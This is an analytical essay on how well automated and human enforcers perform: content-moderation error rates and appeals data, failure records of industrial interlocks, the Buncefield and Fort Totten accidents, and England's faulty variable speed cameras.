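YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic left too few reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check, and miss more violations, or let the software remove videos without review, and take down more that broke no rule. It let the software remove them, and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety.

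| YouTube, worldwide | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Most of these counts, including the lower figure for the first quarter's removals, come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The higher figure comes from Tubefilter (2020).

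The additional 159,000 appeals came with about 120,000 additional reinstatements. If the usual appeals succeeded at the usual rate, about three-quarters of the extra ones succeeded, so the extra removals were probably wrong much more often than the usual ones. But the table doesn't give the share of all removals that were wrong. Reinstated videos made up 1.4 percent of removals, which is surely an underestimate of that share, because owners appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. Owners also had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube had stopped giving most of them a strike, which is a penalty on the account, when no person had reviewed the video.

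By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. A significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2020). Reviewers make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to the same article, reposted by Low (2020).

This doesn't show that a reviewer does better than a classifier at the same task, because YouTube had chosen to remove videos more readily. That probably caught more real violations as well as more innocent videos. The counts of removals and appeals don't measure how many violations YouTube missed before or after the change.

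Losing reviewers led Facebook and Instagram to remove fewer posts under some rules. The table shows how many posts the company acted on. Most of the figures come from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), and those for the third quarter come from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| Posts acted on in 2020 (millions) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
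|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

Rosen explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation. On Instagram, enforcement in both areas fell sharply when the reviewers left and recovered as they returned, which suggests that the software alone missed most of these posts. The enforcement figures for suicide posts on Facebook itself are harder to interpret, because they fell from 5 million to 1.7 million in the first quarter, when reviewers were absent for only the last few weeks. Something else was reducing them too.

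Facebook acted on more hate speech, by contrast, which Rosen attributes to better detection in English, Spanish and Burmese. Rosen also reports that the share of this hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89 to 95 percent. This share leaves out posts that nobody found, so it doesn't show how much of all hate speech the software caught. It can also rise because fewer reviewers are working. If software finds 89 posts and user reports lead to 11 more, the share is 89 percent. If reviewers then have time for only five of the reported posts, the share becomes 95 percent, though the software is no better. In this case, most of the rise came from the software finding more posts, since the total Facebook acted on more than doubled.

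Facebook also lost much of its ability to count its mistakes. It couldn't always offer appeals, so the number of appeals fell almost to zero in every category. The company restored 533,000 posts without a formal appeal after removing them as terrorism. It also couldn't calculate how much nudity and graphic violence users were still seeing, because that measure, like appeals, depended on the reviewers who had gone home.

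### What "accuracy" means in the European files

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the error rates of their automated moderation every six months. In February 2026 they had to use a common template for the first time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

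Precision is the share of removals that are correct. Recall is the share of violations that the system catches, or 100 percent minus the miss rate. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave a post alone.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
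| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software has a perfect score for accuracy even though it missed nearly half of all violations, because almost all posts are harmless. If 10 posts in 10,000 break a rule and the software catches five of them without any false alarms, it has made 9,995 correct decisions. YouTube's three figures together imply that about 1.1 percent of the cases were violations, so software that never removed anything would also have been 98.9 percent accurate.

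TikTok appears less accurate than Facebook, but the two companies must have measured very different collections of posts. For every 100 violations, TikTok's precision and recall imply about 6.2 misses and 2.3 wrong removals, or 8.5 errors. If those errors make up 8.2 percent of all cases, about 100 of every 104 cases were violations. A random sample of TikTok videos would contain a far smaller share, since the company removed only about 0.5 percent of uploads worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok probably tested its software on videos that reviewers or automated systems had already flagged, in which case its recall leaves out violations that neither had flagged.

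Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe the same cases. For every 100 violations, a system with that precision and recall would miss 5 and wrongly remove about 6 harmless posts. That makes about 11 errors in at least 106 cases, so its accuracy would be about 90 percent or higher, but Snapchat reported 84 percent.

The definitions also change over time. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the company's accuracy for the first half of 2025 as 99.2 percent, and the next report gives 91.8 percent. A new definition is a much more likely explanation than a tenfold rise in TikTok's error rate in six months.

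### How much is automatic

In the second round of harmonised reports, from August 2026, TikTok counted about 104 million removals in the EU over six months, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

An overall percentage can hide how much the use of automation varies by rule. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that software made 81 percent of removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025. Nearly half of those removals were for spam, and software made over 99 percent of spam removals. The software share was 49 percent for hateful conduct, 15 percent for bullying and harassment, and 11 percent for violence and incitement. On Snapchat, proactive automated tools accounted for less than 1 percent of hate-speech enforcement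 in the EU, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Human moderators therefore get many of the cases that are hardest to judge. Even if platforms published their moderators' error rates, comparing them directly with the software's would be unfair, like comparing the death rates of two surgeons when only one takes the most difficult operations. But the law requires error rates only for automated systems. Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that a group of experts commissioned by Facebook called in 2019 for such measures for both human and automated decisions.

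The human error rate can't be reliably worked out by subtracting automated errors from Meta's total. Meta put the precision of all its removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 at just over 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram. Its EU file lists 96 and 97 percent for automated decisions. If both sets of figures were right for the same posts, people would have to have made most of the mistakes, but the figures cover different regions and periods, and perhaps use different definitions of a mistake.

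Even the share of automated decisions is uncertain. Platforms must also submit a record of each decision to an EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these records with the platforms' own reports. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database had 169 million. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content, but the database had 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because most were made on the day the content appeared.

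### What appeals can and cannot show

Users in the EU appealed against 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed almost 50 million of them, or 30 percent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30 percent covers only appealed decisions, so it isn't the error rate for all decisions. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied recorded 630 million decisions in six months, which would be about 2.5 billion in two years. At that rate, users appealed against at most about 7 percent of decisions, and platforms reversed about 2 percent.

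The real error rate is probably somewhere in between, as with New York's contested camera fines, because users whose posts broke no rule are more likely to appeal but don't always do so.

Snap's *Union européenne* (2026) shows how much a reversal rate depends on its denominator. In 2025, after scanning for images of child sexual abuse, Snap enforced its rules 61,774 times against EU users. They appealed 12,246 of these decisions, and Snap overturned 1,012, which is 8.3 percent of appeals but only 1.6 percent of enforcements. Users appealed about a fifth of Snap's enforcement decisions, compared with fewer than 3 percent of YouTube's removals in 2020, so the number of decisions reversed is not a sound basis for comparing platforms.

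Snap also counts a decision as overturned if its policy has changed since. If a platform correctly removed a post in May, relaxed the rule in June and restored the post on appeal in July, the reversal would be counted in the same way as one that corrected a mistake.

The number of appeals can stay the same while mistakes increase. According to Davy, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in late 2024. The number of appeals hardly changed, but the number that succeeded more than doubled.

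Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,000 rulings between April 2025 and March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where the centre could see the post, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions. In another 7,378, the platform failed to supply the post, and the centre found for the user by default. Including these defaults raises the overturn rate to 88 percent, but they show only that platforms don't send the evidence, not that their decisions were wrong.

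| Dispute about | Overturned after review |
|---|---|
| A post the platform removed | 52% |
| A post the platform left up | 63% |
| A suspended account | 35% |

People usually bring such a dispute only when they feel strongly that the platform was wrong, so we can learn little about ordinary decisions from these percentages. But unlike most appeals data, they include complaints about posts that platforms left up. For hate speech, the centre disagreed with 45 percent of the removals it reviewed and with 70 percent of the decisions to leave a post up. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the platforms would need to tell hate speech from other speech more reliably, because moving a threshold wouldn't reduce both.

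### A million wrong removals

If a platform removes 100 million posts with a precision of 99 percent, a million of those removals are wrong. Almost no platform in the European files has a precision that high. If the precision TikTok reported for late 2025 also held in the first half of 2026, its software wrongly removed about 2.3 million posts in the EU in those six months.

These mistakes may not be spread evenly. Suppose that 2 million of the 100 million removed posts are in one dialect, and that the model often mistakes a friendly expression in that dialect for a slur. If half of the million mistakes are in the dialect, a quarter of the removals in it are wrong, compared with about 0.5 percent elsewhere. The platform can still truthfully report a precision of 99 percent. An auditor who checked 1,000 removals at random would find about ten mistakes, five of them among the 20 or so posts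 in the dialect. The auditor would see nothing unusual without sorting the posts by dialect.

Appeals might not reveal the problem either. Davy points out that some groups are much less likely to appeal than others. If speakers of the dialect rarely appeal, they could have the highest number of wrongful removals and still file an ordinary number of complaints.

Ten thousand moderators who each removed 10,000 posts and got 1 percent wrong would also make a million mistakes. Many of them might not know the dialect either, but a user who posted the same friendly expression again might reach one who understood it. The model would probably remove the second post too.

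The European files should make such clusters easier to find, because the template asks for error rates in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, and X covered seven languages. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, analysed 439 million records from the database of individual decisions and found that it doesn't record the language of the post, so it can't fill these gaps. They also found that platforms applied 99 percent of decisions across the whole European Economic Area, so a mistake usually affects readers in every country.

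Even a complete table of error figures by language could miss errors on posts that use a dialect or a reclaimed insult, or that discuss a medical topic. A random sample may include too few of these posts, so auditors would learn more by deliberately checking the kinds of posts that the model is likely to misunderstand.

### Human moderators disagree too

Human moderators are a poor standard of truth if two of them often disagree about the same post. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of posts on which they agree, but this overstates it when violations are rare.

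Suppose two moderators judge the same 100 posts, and each removes ten. Both remove the same five posts, each removes another five that the other leaves up, and both leave up the remaining 85. They agree on 90 percent of posts, but when one removes a post, the other removes it only half the time. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two moderators who each removed ten posts at random would agree on 82 percent of posts on average. The pair in this example beats that by 8 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their kappa is 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

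A small test suggests that moderators can miss many violations. Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported to Facebook 300 posts that they believed broke its rules, and moderators removed only about half, according to Gizmodo. They published the results in January 2020, before the reviewers went home, so the pandemic can't explain them. Some of the posts may have been within Facebook's rules, in which case the test measured how differently the researchers and the moderators interpreted those rules. The results from Appeals Centre Europe are ambiguous in the same way, because its staff apply the platforms' own policies and often reach the opposite decision.

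Moderators also get tired, and some spend their shifts looking at suicide, violence and child abuse. Distress might lead a moderator to review a post too quickly, or to quit and be replaced by someone less experienced. The EU rules require platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications and languages, but not how their accuracy changes during a shift or over a year, so these reports don't show how tiredness and distress affect moderators' errors.

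The laboratory experiments on rare targets are most relevant when platforms have people label samples of what users see to estimate how many violations the platforms have missed. Reviewers who handle flagged posts see many violations, so rarity should affect them less. In Facebook's first estimate from such a sample, hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, according to Rosen. In an ordinary sample, violations are rarer than the weapons in most baggage-screening experiments, so labellers may overlook many of them. The platform would then underestimate its misses. It could reduce the problem by adding known violations to the sample and counting how many the labellers find.

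### Language models as moderators

Older classifiers are trained on many labelled examples and then give each post a score. A large language model can also read a policy and apply it to a post, which is closer to what a human moderator does. Meta reported in December 2025 that in one test the latest language models were better than both its existing software and its human review at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common trick of scammers.

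Unlike the 2020 figures, this result compares people and automated systems directly, and it is evidence against the assumption that people are always more accurate. But Meta published no error rates with it, and models may be unusually well suited to detecting impersonation. A model might recognise thousands of celebrities, while a moderator may never have heard of a singer who is famous in another country. The result is weak evidence about bullying, where the same words can be a joke between friends or a threat.

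The way the correct answers are chosen can determine the result of a comparison between a model and human moderators. If a platform treats its moderators' majority vote as correct, the model is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with them. If specialists with more time settle the answers instead, both the model and the ordinary moderators can be marked wrong, and the test can show which is wrong more often. The test should also compare them at the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise a model that simply removes more posts will appear better at finding violations.

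Meta plans to use language models more widely over the next few years and to keep people for the most sensitive and difficult cases. Its moderators' error rate could then rise even if each moderator became more skilful, because the models would be handling the easy cases.

Meta is also starting to use AI to measure how many violations remain on its platforms. AI could label far more posts than people can, without errors caused by fatigue. But suppose 100 violating posts get past the enforcement model, and the measuring model misses 80 of them for the same reason. Meta would count only 20. If an update made both models miss another kind of violation, more harmful posts would get through and the published figure might not change. Having people label some of the same posts could help Meta notice violations that both models miss.

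## Failure records and accident reports on industrial interlocks

Interlocks are much easier to measure than content moderation, where two moderators can disagree about whether a post breaks a rule. A shutdown valve either closes in time or it doesn't, and a technician can send it a signal, time the response and write down the result. Some plants have kept good records of how their interlocks fail.

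### How plants classify failures

Engineers call a failure safe if it can't stop the device from protecting the plant, though it may cause a needless shutdown. A dangerous failure leaves the device unable to act. A dirty smoke detector lens is a dangerous but detected failure if the detector's self-check alerts the control room. A stuck valve that nothing reports is a dangerous undetected failure, or silent failure.

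Hauge and colleagues, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notes from six Norwegian oil and gas plants with the help of plant staff. The table uses their counts of dangerous undetected failures and operating hours. The third column applies the formula for a hidden fault, assuming a yearly test.

| Device | Years of use per hidden dangerous failure | Chance of being broken when needed | Beta factor |
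|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector | 365 | 1 in 730 | 15% |
| Gas detector | 100 | 1 in 200 | 15% |
| Pressure sensor | 84 | 1 in 170 | 15% |
| Pressure relief valve | 57 | 1 in 115 | 11% |
| Fire damper | 41 | 1 in 80 | 20% |
| Level sensor | 26 | 1 in 50 | 15% |
| Shutdown valve | 10 | 1 in 20 | 12% |

Shutdown valves failed about 35 times as often as smoke detectors. But in more than half of the valve failures, the valve closed too slowly, and a slow valve may still prevent an accident.

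Detected failures were usually less of a problem because staff normally repaired them within a few days. In several cases, though, the repair took weeks, during which the plant was as unprotected as if the failure had gone undetected.

### Faults that several devices share

The handbook that Norwegian engineers had been using gave a beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause, of 5 to 7 percent. The values in the table are two to four times as high. For the pair of devices in the earlier theoretical example, raising the beta factor from 5 to 15 percent would increase the chance that both are broken from 0.00024 to about 0.00068.

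Twelve events accounted for 68 of the 279 shutdown-valve failures. In one, 19 valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. In another, 11 valves were of a type that opens when it loses power, but their locations needed valves that close. A spare valve of the same type would not have helped in either case.

Hauge and colleagues attribute about 45 percent of the shared valve failures to design, 35 percent to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20 percent to the environment, such as cold or corrosion. These shares are partly a matter of judgement, but they suggest that people cause most of the shared failures of automatic devices. Even testing can cause them, as when a mistake in one test procedure left a gas detector, and perhaps ten others, wrongly calibrated. Elsewhere, after some maintenance, an operator forgot to restore the gas pressure that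 a fire-fighting water system needs to release water.

The beta factors are uncertain. Three ways of calculating the factor for shutdown valves gave 10, 16 and 24 percent, and Hauge and colleagues settled on 12. Individual plants ranged from 5 to 40 percent, so an average may be badly wrong for any one of them. The method also counts faults as a shared failure only if they were discovered at about the same time. If the same corrosion disables one valve this year and another next year, the method counts two independent failures.

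Plants often missed patterns in their own equipment failures. In one case, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test together, and all six failed again two years later. The staff did not investigate the cause further.

### An operator doing the same job

If a level sensor, a controller and a shutdown valve protect a tank from overfilling, and technicians test them once a year, the sensor or the valve would be broken about one time in 15 when needed. This estimate uses the Norwegian failure rates from Hauge and colleagues, who didn't study controllers. Analysts commonly assume that an operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail one time in ten, which is only a little worse.

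But an operator who replaces the controller also needs a working sensor and valve, so the whole chain would fail about one time in six. With monthly tests, the automatic chain would fail about one time in 180, while the chain with the operator would still fail about one time in ten. The interlock's main advantage is therefore that regular testing can make it much more reliable.

The figure for the operator is also much less certain, because analysts usually assume it rather than measure it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven risk analyses that British fuel depots had submitted to the safety regulator. In all seven, human error dominated some of the estimates, and the quality of the data varied widely.

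Some of the analysts had split an event into several steps and multiplied the error probabilities as if the steps were independent. Suppose an operator sends fuel to the wrong tank, watches the wrong gauge and then dismisses the alarm from the tank that is really filling. If each error has a probability of one in ten, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a thousand. But an operator who is confused about which tank is filling could make all three errors for that reason.

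Analysts may also describe the actions of several people as an operator's response. At one depot that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, a high-level alarm sounded at the jetty where ships unloaded. The jetty operator had to contact the ship and site staff, who had to stop the pumps and close the valves.

### Workers who bypass the guards

Sometimes an interlock doesn't work because someone has disabled it on purpose. Many factory machines have a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. A worker can bridge the switch with a wire, or remove it, and run the machine with the door open.

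Accident investigators for Germany's statutory insurers suspected that workers often bypassed protective devices on machines, but nobody had a reliable estimate, according to *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). For the insurers' study, more than 1,000 safety experts estimated, on average, that workers had bypassed a third of all protective devices, temporarily or permanently. Workers often did this while setting up a machine or looking for a fault, and an important reason was that the guard kept them from seeing what the machine was doing. Some maintenance was impossible without bypassing the guard, according to DGUV (2006), the insurers' association.

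EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports that a later survey of about 840 safety specialists, carried out between 2019 and 2022, found tampering on more than a quarter of machines. The survey put the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal, and found that managers mostly tolerated the tampering. The earlier figure of a third counts devices and the later one counts machines, so the drop doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Both figures are also based on opinions rather than inspections. DGUV recruited people for the later survey at trade fairs and through social media, among other places, and specialists who had seen a lot of tampering may have been more likely to answer.

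The explanation for the tampering is more convincing than the percentages. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most of it on guards that don't suit the way people use the machine and that workers therefore see as harassment. A door switch stops the machine whether a worker is reaching towards a blade or only wants to see where the material has jammed. In the second case the stop seems needless to the worker, and many such stops give workers the same reason to bypass the guard as doctors have to override useless alerts.

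But bypassing a guard can be more dangerous than overriding an alert, because the bypass stays in place. A doctor who overrides an alert usually dismisses only that one. If someone bridges the switch on a guard door, a worker on the next shift may open the door expecting the machine to stop.

### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was designed to set off three alarms as the tank filled. A separate switch, positioned above those alarm levels, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the valves automatically.

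The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by the regulators who investigated, states that the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3.05 a.m. The petrol kept rising, but the reading stayed the same, so none of the three alarms could sound. The supervisors relied on those alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Their screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

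The separate switch didn't work either. At 5.37 a.m. petrol began to spill from the roof, and the vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

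The switch had failed because its test lever had no padlock to hold it in place. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which set off the alarm as if the tank were full, and then returned it to the horizontal. The same model could also warn that a tank was nearly empty, which technicians tested by lowering the lever. On a tank that needed protection against overfilling, a lowered lever disabled the switch. The manufacturer hadn't made the padlock's purpose clear, and the contractor that installed the switch didn't fit one because it thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

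The formula for hidden faults assumes that a device works just after a test. At Buncefield, a technician could test the switch, hear the alarm and still leave it disabled, so more frequent tests would not have made the switch safer.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called the contractor. Nobody found the cause, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck because staff hadn't recorded it in the defect log. The supervisors knew they couldn't fully trust the system. They had brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one had asked for a back-up switch.

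The gauge and the switch were physically separate, but the same contractor looked after both and the same managers failed to follow up their faults, so the two protections were less independent than they looked on paper. The Competent Authority also notes that a fault in either device increased the depot's reliance on the other. Another busy petrol tank had operated without a high-level switch for at least nine months. A depot can operate this way for a long time because a missing switch makes no difference until everything else has failed.

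Comparing the stuck gauge's reading with the filling data could have revealed the fault. Later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm if the two didn't match, for example if the level stayed the same while fuel was flowing in. Such an alarm would have given the supervisors up to two and a half hours to act. The switch's manufacturer has since added a pin that prevents the lever from dropping.

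### Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's Metrorail divides its track into about 3,000 sections, each with a track circuit that detects trains. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end of the section. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so when the signal doesn't reach the receiver, the system treats the section as occupied and slows or stops the train behind.

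This design is fail-safe because a broken wire also stops the signal, so the system responds as if a train were there. But it does not protect against a false signal that resembles the real one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found such a signal in a circuit near Fort Totten station. The transmitter's electronics produced the signal, which reached the receiver through the equipment racks instead of the rails.

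On 17 June 2009 a crew replaced part of this circuit and had to increase the transmitter's power to make it work. The extra power made the false signal strong enough to hide a train. The circuit also began to flicker between "occupied" and "empty" when no train was there. The crew watched two trains pass and saw no problem with detection, although according to the recorded data the circuit had failed to detect the first one. They reported the flickering and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it.

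For the next five days the circuit missed almost every train. An undetected train received no speed command and began to brake, but it normally coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. On the afternoon of 22 June, one driver was going slowly because of traffic ahead, and the train stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system treated the section as empty and sent the train behind a speed command of 55 miles per hour. Its driver applied the emergency brake, but the stopped train had come into full view too late to avoid a collision. The crash killed nine people, including that driver.

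The control-room software could recognise many of the circuit's false readings and raise alarms. But it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week across the network, or one every 76 seconds on average. The transit authority had classed these alarms as minor, so the software deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision. About 100 circuits produced most of the alarms, so repairing those would have made the rest much easier to notice.

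The transit authority also had a clear warning in 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains within a short time. Both times the driver of the following train saw the train ahead and braked, stopping about 50 feet short the first time and 20 feet short the second. Engineers found that a circuit could detect a train at either end of a section and still miss one in the middle. They told technicians to test the middle as well, and they wrote software to search the records for trains that had disappeared from detection.

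None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 collision knew about the improved test. A second crew had done a routine check at Fort Totten on 17 June, but it tested only near one end of the section, and the circuit passed. When investigators tested the middle after the collision, the circuit failed. The transit authority had no records showing that staff had run the software every month, as the engineers had recommended. Archived data later showed that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

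The drivers were a second safeguard, and at Rosslyn they prevented two collisions. The driver at Fort Totten had less chance to prevent one. The train had stopped and restarted, as trains often did in rush-hour traffic, and the NTSB thought the driver had probably come to trust the automatic system.

In late 2009 technicians tested 1,482 other circuits and found the same kind of false signal in 82 of them, all of which used the same manufacturer's equipment. The signal was strong enough to need correcting in only eight.

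### Few emergencies and simple rules

The Norwegian failure rates come mostly from tests, because real emergencies are rare. A device can pass a test and still fail in an emergency. At one Norwegian plant, ten pipeline valves closed properly at normal pressure but not at low pressure, when the plant would need them to close.

Maintenance notes are also incomplete. Most notes on smoke detectors recorded only that someone had replaced the detector. Hauge and colleagues counted 23 flame detector failures, but left out another 34 in an old type of detector that one plant had since replaced. Records can overcount failures too. At some plants, staff tested relief valves by listening for them to open, and recorded a failure if it was too noisy to tell.

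Accident reports have the opposite bias, because investigators rarely write long reports about cases where the interlock worked. We can learn from Buncefield and Fort Totten how protections can fail together, but not how often this happens.

Even with these reservations, a smoke detector that is broken one time in 730 when needed is a very good enforcer, and few people could do as well watching an empty room for a year. A second device can improve the protection further if it is physically separate and has different weaknesses. But these devices enforce very simple rules, such as keeping a tank below a certain level. A technician can test one by raising a lever to imitate a full tank, and everyone agrees on what should happen next. No equivalent test exists for whether a moderator or a classifier can recognise bullying.

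## Investigations of automated enforcers that failed unnoticed

Technicians can find a stuck valve by trying to close it, but a software fault is harder to find when the software still gives the right answer nearly every time. Speed cameras and hospital alerts have run with such faults for years, until a driver complained or someone happened to notice a missing warning.

### Cameras that used the wrong speed limit

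On some English motorways the speed limit changes with the traffic. Electronic signs show the current limit and cameras enforce it, so correct enforcement depends on both the car's speed and the limit the driver could see. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A roads, began upgrading these cameras in 2019. Afterwards some of them occasionally applied the wrong limit.

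National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) attributes the anomaly to "a slight delay" between the signs and the cameras. Cameras are supposed to allow drivers a ten-second grace period after a limit changes, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* GB News' *Major speed camera error could lead to £2,500 payouts* reports that the cameras weren't applying it.

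Suppose the limit rises from 40 to 60 miles per hour and a driver speeds up to 55. A camera that still has the old limit records the driver as 15 over. If the limit falls from 60 to 40 instead, a camera with no grace period catches drivers who have had no time to brake. A camera that updates late can also miss violations, such as a driver who continues at 55 after the limit has dropped to 40. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), a repost from the magazine Auto Express, mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds that may have let some speeding drivers escape this way.

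The fault affected 154 cameras, according to the terms of reference in the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026). In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, the minister Simon Lightwood reported about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of about six million. That is about one in 2,300, a very low rate for any enforcer. The count covers only false alarms, and nobody has published a figure for the drivers the cameras missed.

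The fault was also hard to notice because each camera made only about four of these mistakes a year, too few for anyone watching a single camera to see a pattern. A reviewer who sees only the car, its speed and the limit the camera was using can't catch the mistake either, because the error is in the limit itself. Few drivers would remember exactly when a sign had changed, though some who challenged their fines in court had dashcam footage that proved it, according to GB News.

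| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways begins upgrading the cameras |
| January 2025 | National Highways first hears of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the Department for Transport about a fault on the M5 motorway, after a challenge to a speeding offence |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
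| 15 December 2025 | National Highways announces the fault |
| 17 November 2026 | The government publishes an independent review, and the Home Office decides to revoke the cameras' approval |

Because the cameras shared the fault, one challenge on the M5 was enough to expose it in all of them, and National Highways took only about a month to trace it from there to the rest of the country. But by then the company had known of a problem for eight months. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) reports that Tracey Westall's independent review found that National Highways and others had missed ten opportunities to bring the problem under control before the public announcement. The reasons given in the review include wrong assumptions about the fault's cause and scale, too little use of data, and a failure to listen to some of the people involved. At the average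 rate, the cameras would have made about 400 further mistakes between January 2025 and the pause in October.

Ames is a hostile critic of National Highways, but the quotations from the review are harsh on their own. They are more convincing because Westall had little reason to be harsh. Westall is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, and the department's terms of reference for the review ruled out blaming any individual.

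### The cost of not knowing which cases were wrong

Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords that not every activation led to a penalty, so the number of wrongly punished drivers was "considerably lower" than 2,650 (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*, 2026). Some of them may still have suffered badly. Hendy said they could seek compensation for harms such as losing their driving licence.

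The reaction to the fault affected far more cases than the fault itself. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the forces involved to cancel all prosecutions in progress, including those the delay had not affected. As a result, police cancelled tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions, according to Lightwood. Most of those drivers had probably been speeding. Prosecutors can also drop old cases when a police officer is caught inventing a speed, but only that officer's cases, while the camera fault cast doubt on evidence from 22 police areas.

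The repair took much longer than the government had suggested. In December 2025 Lightwood announced that the Home Office had approved a solution. National Highways described it as a data check that would stop wrong prosecutions, and it had to find only about two bad cases a day. But *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that ministers were still describing the solution as "undergoing thorough testing" in October 2026.

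The tests then found a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certification that the police need to use a device's evidence. *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that this in effect made the cameras useless for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its contract for the cameras with Verra Mobility, which also screens New York's speed-camera photographs.

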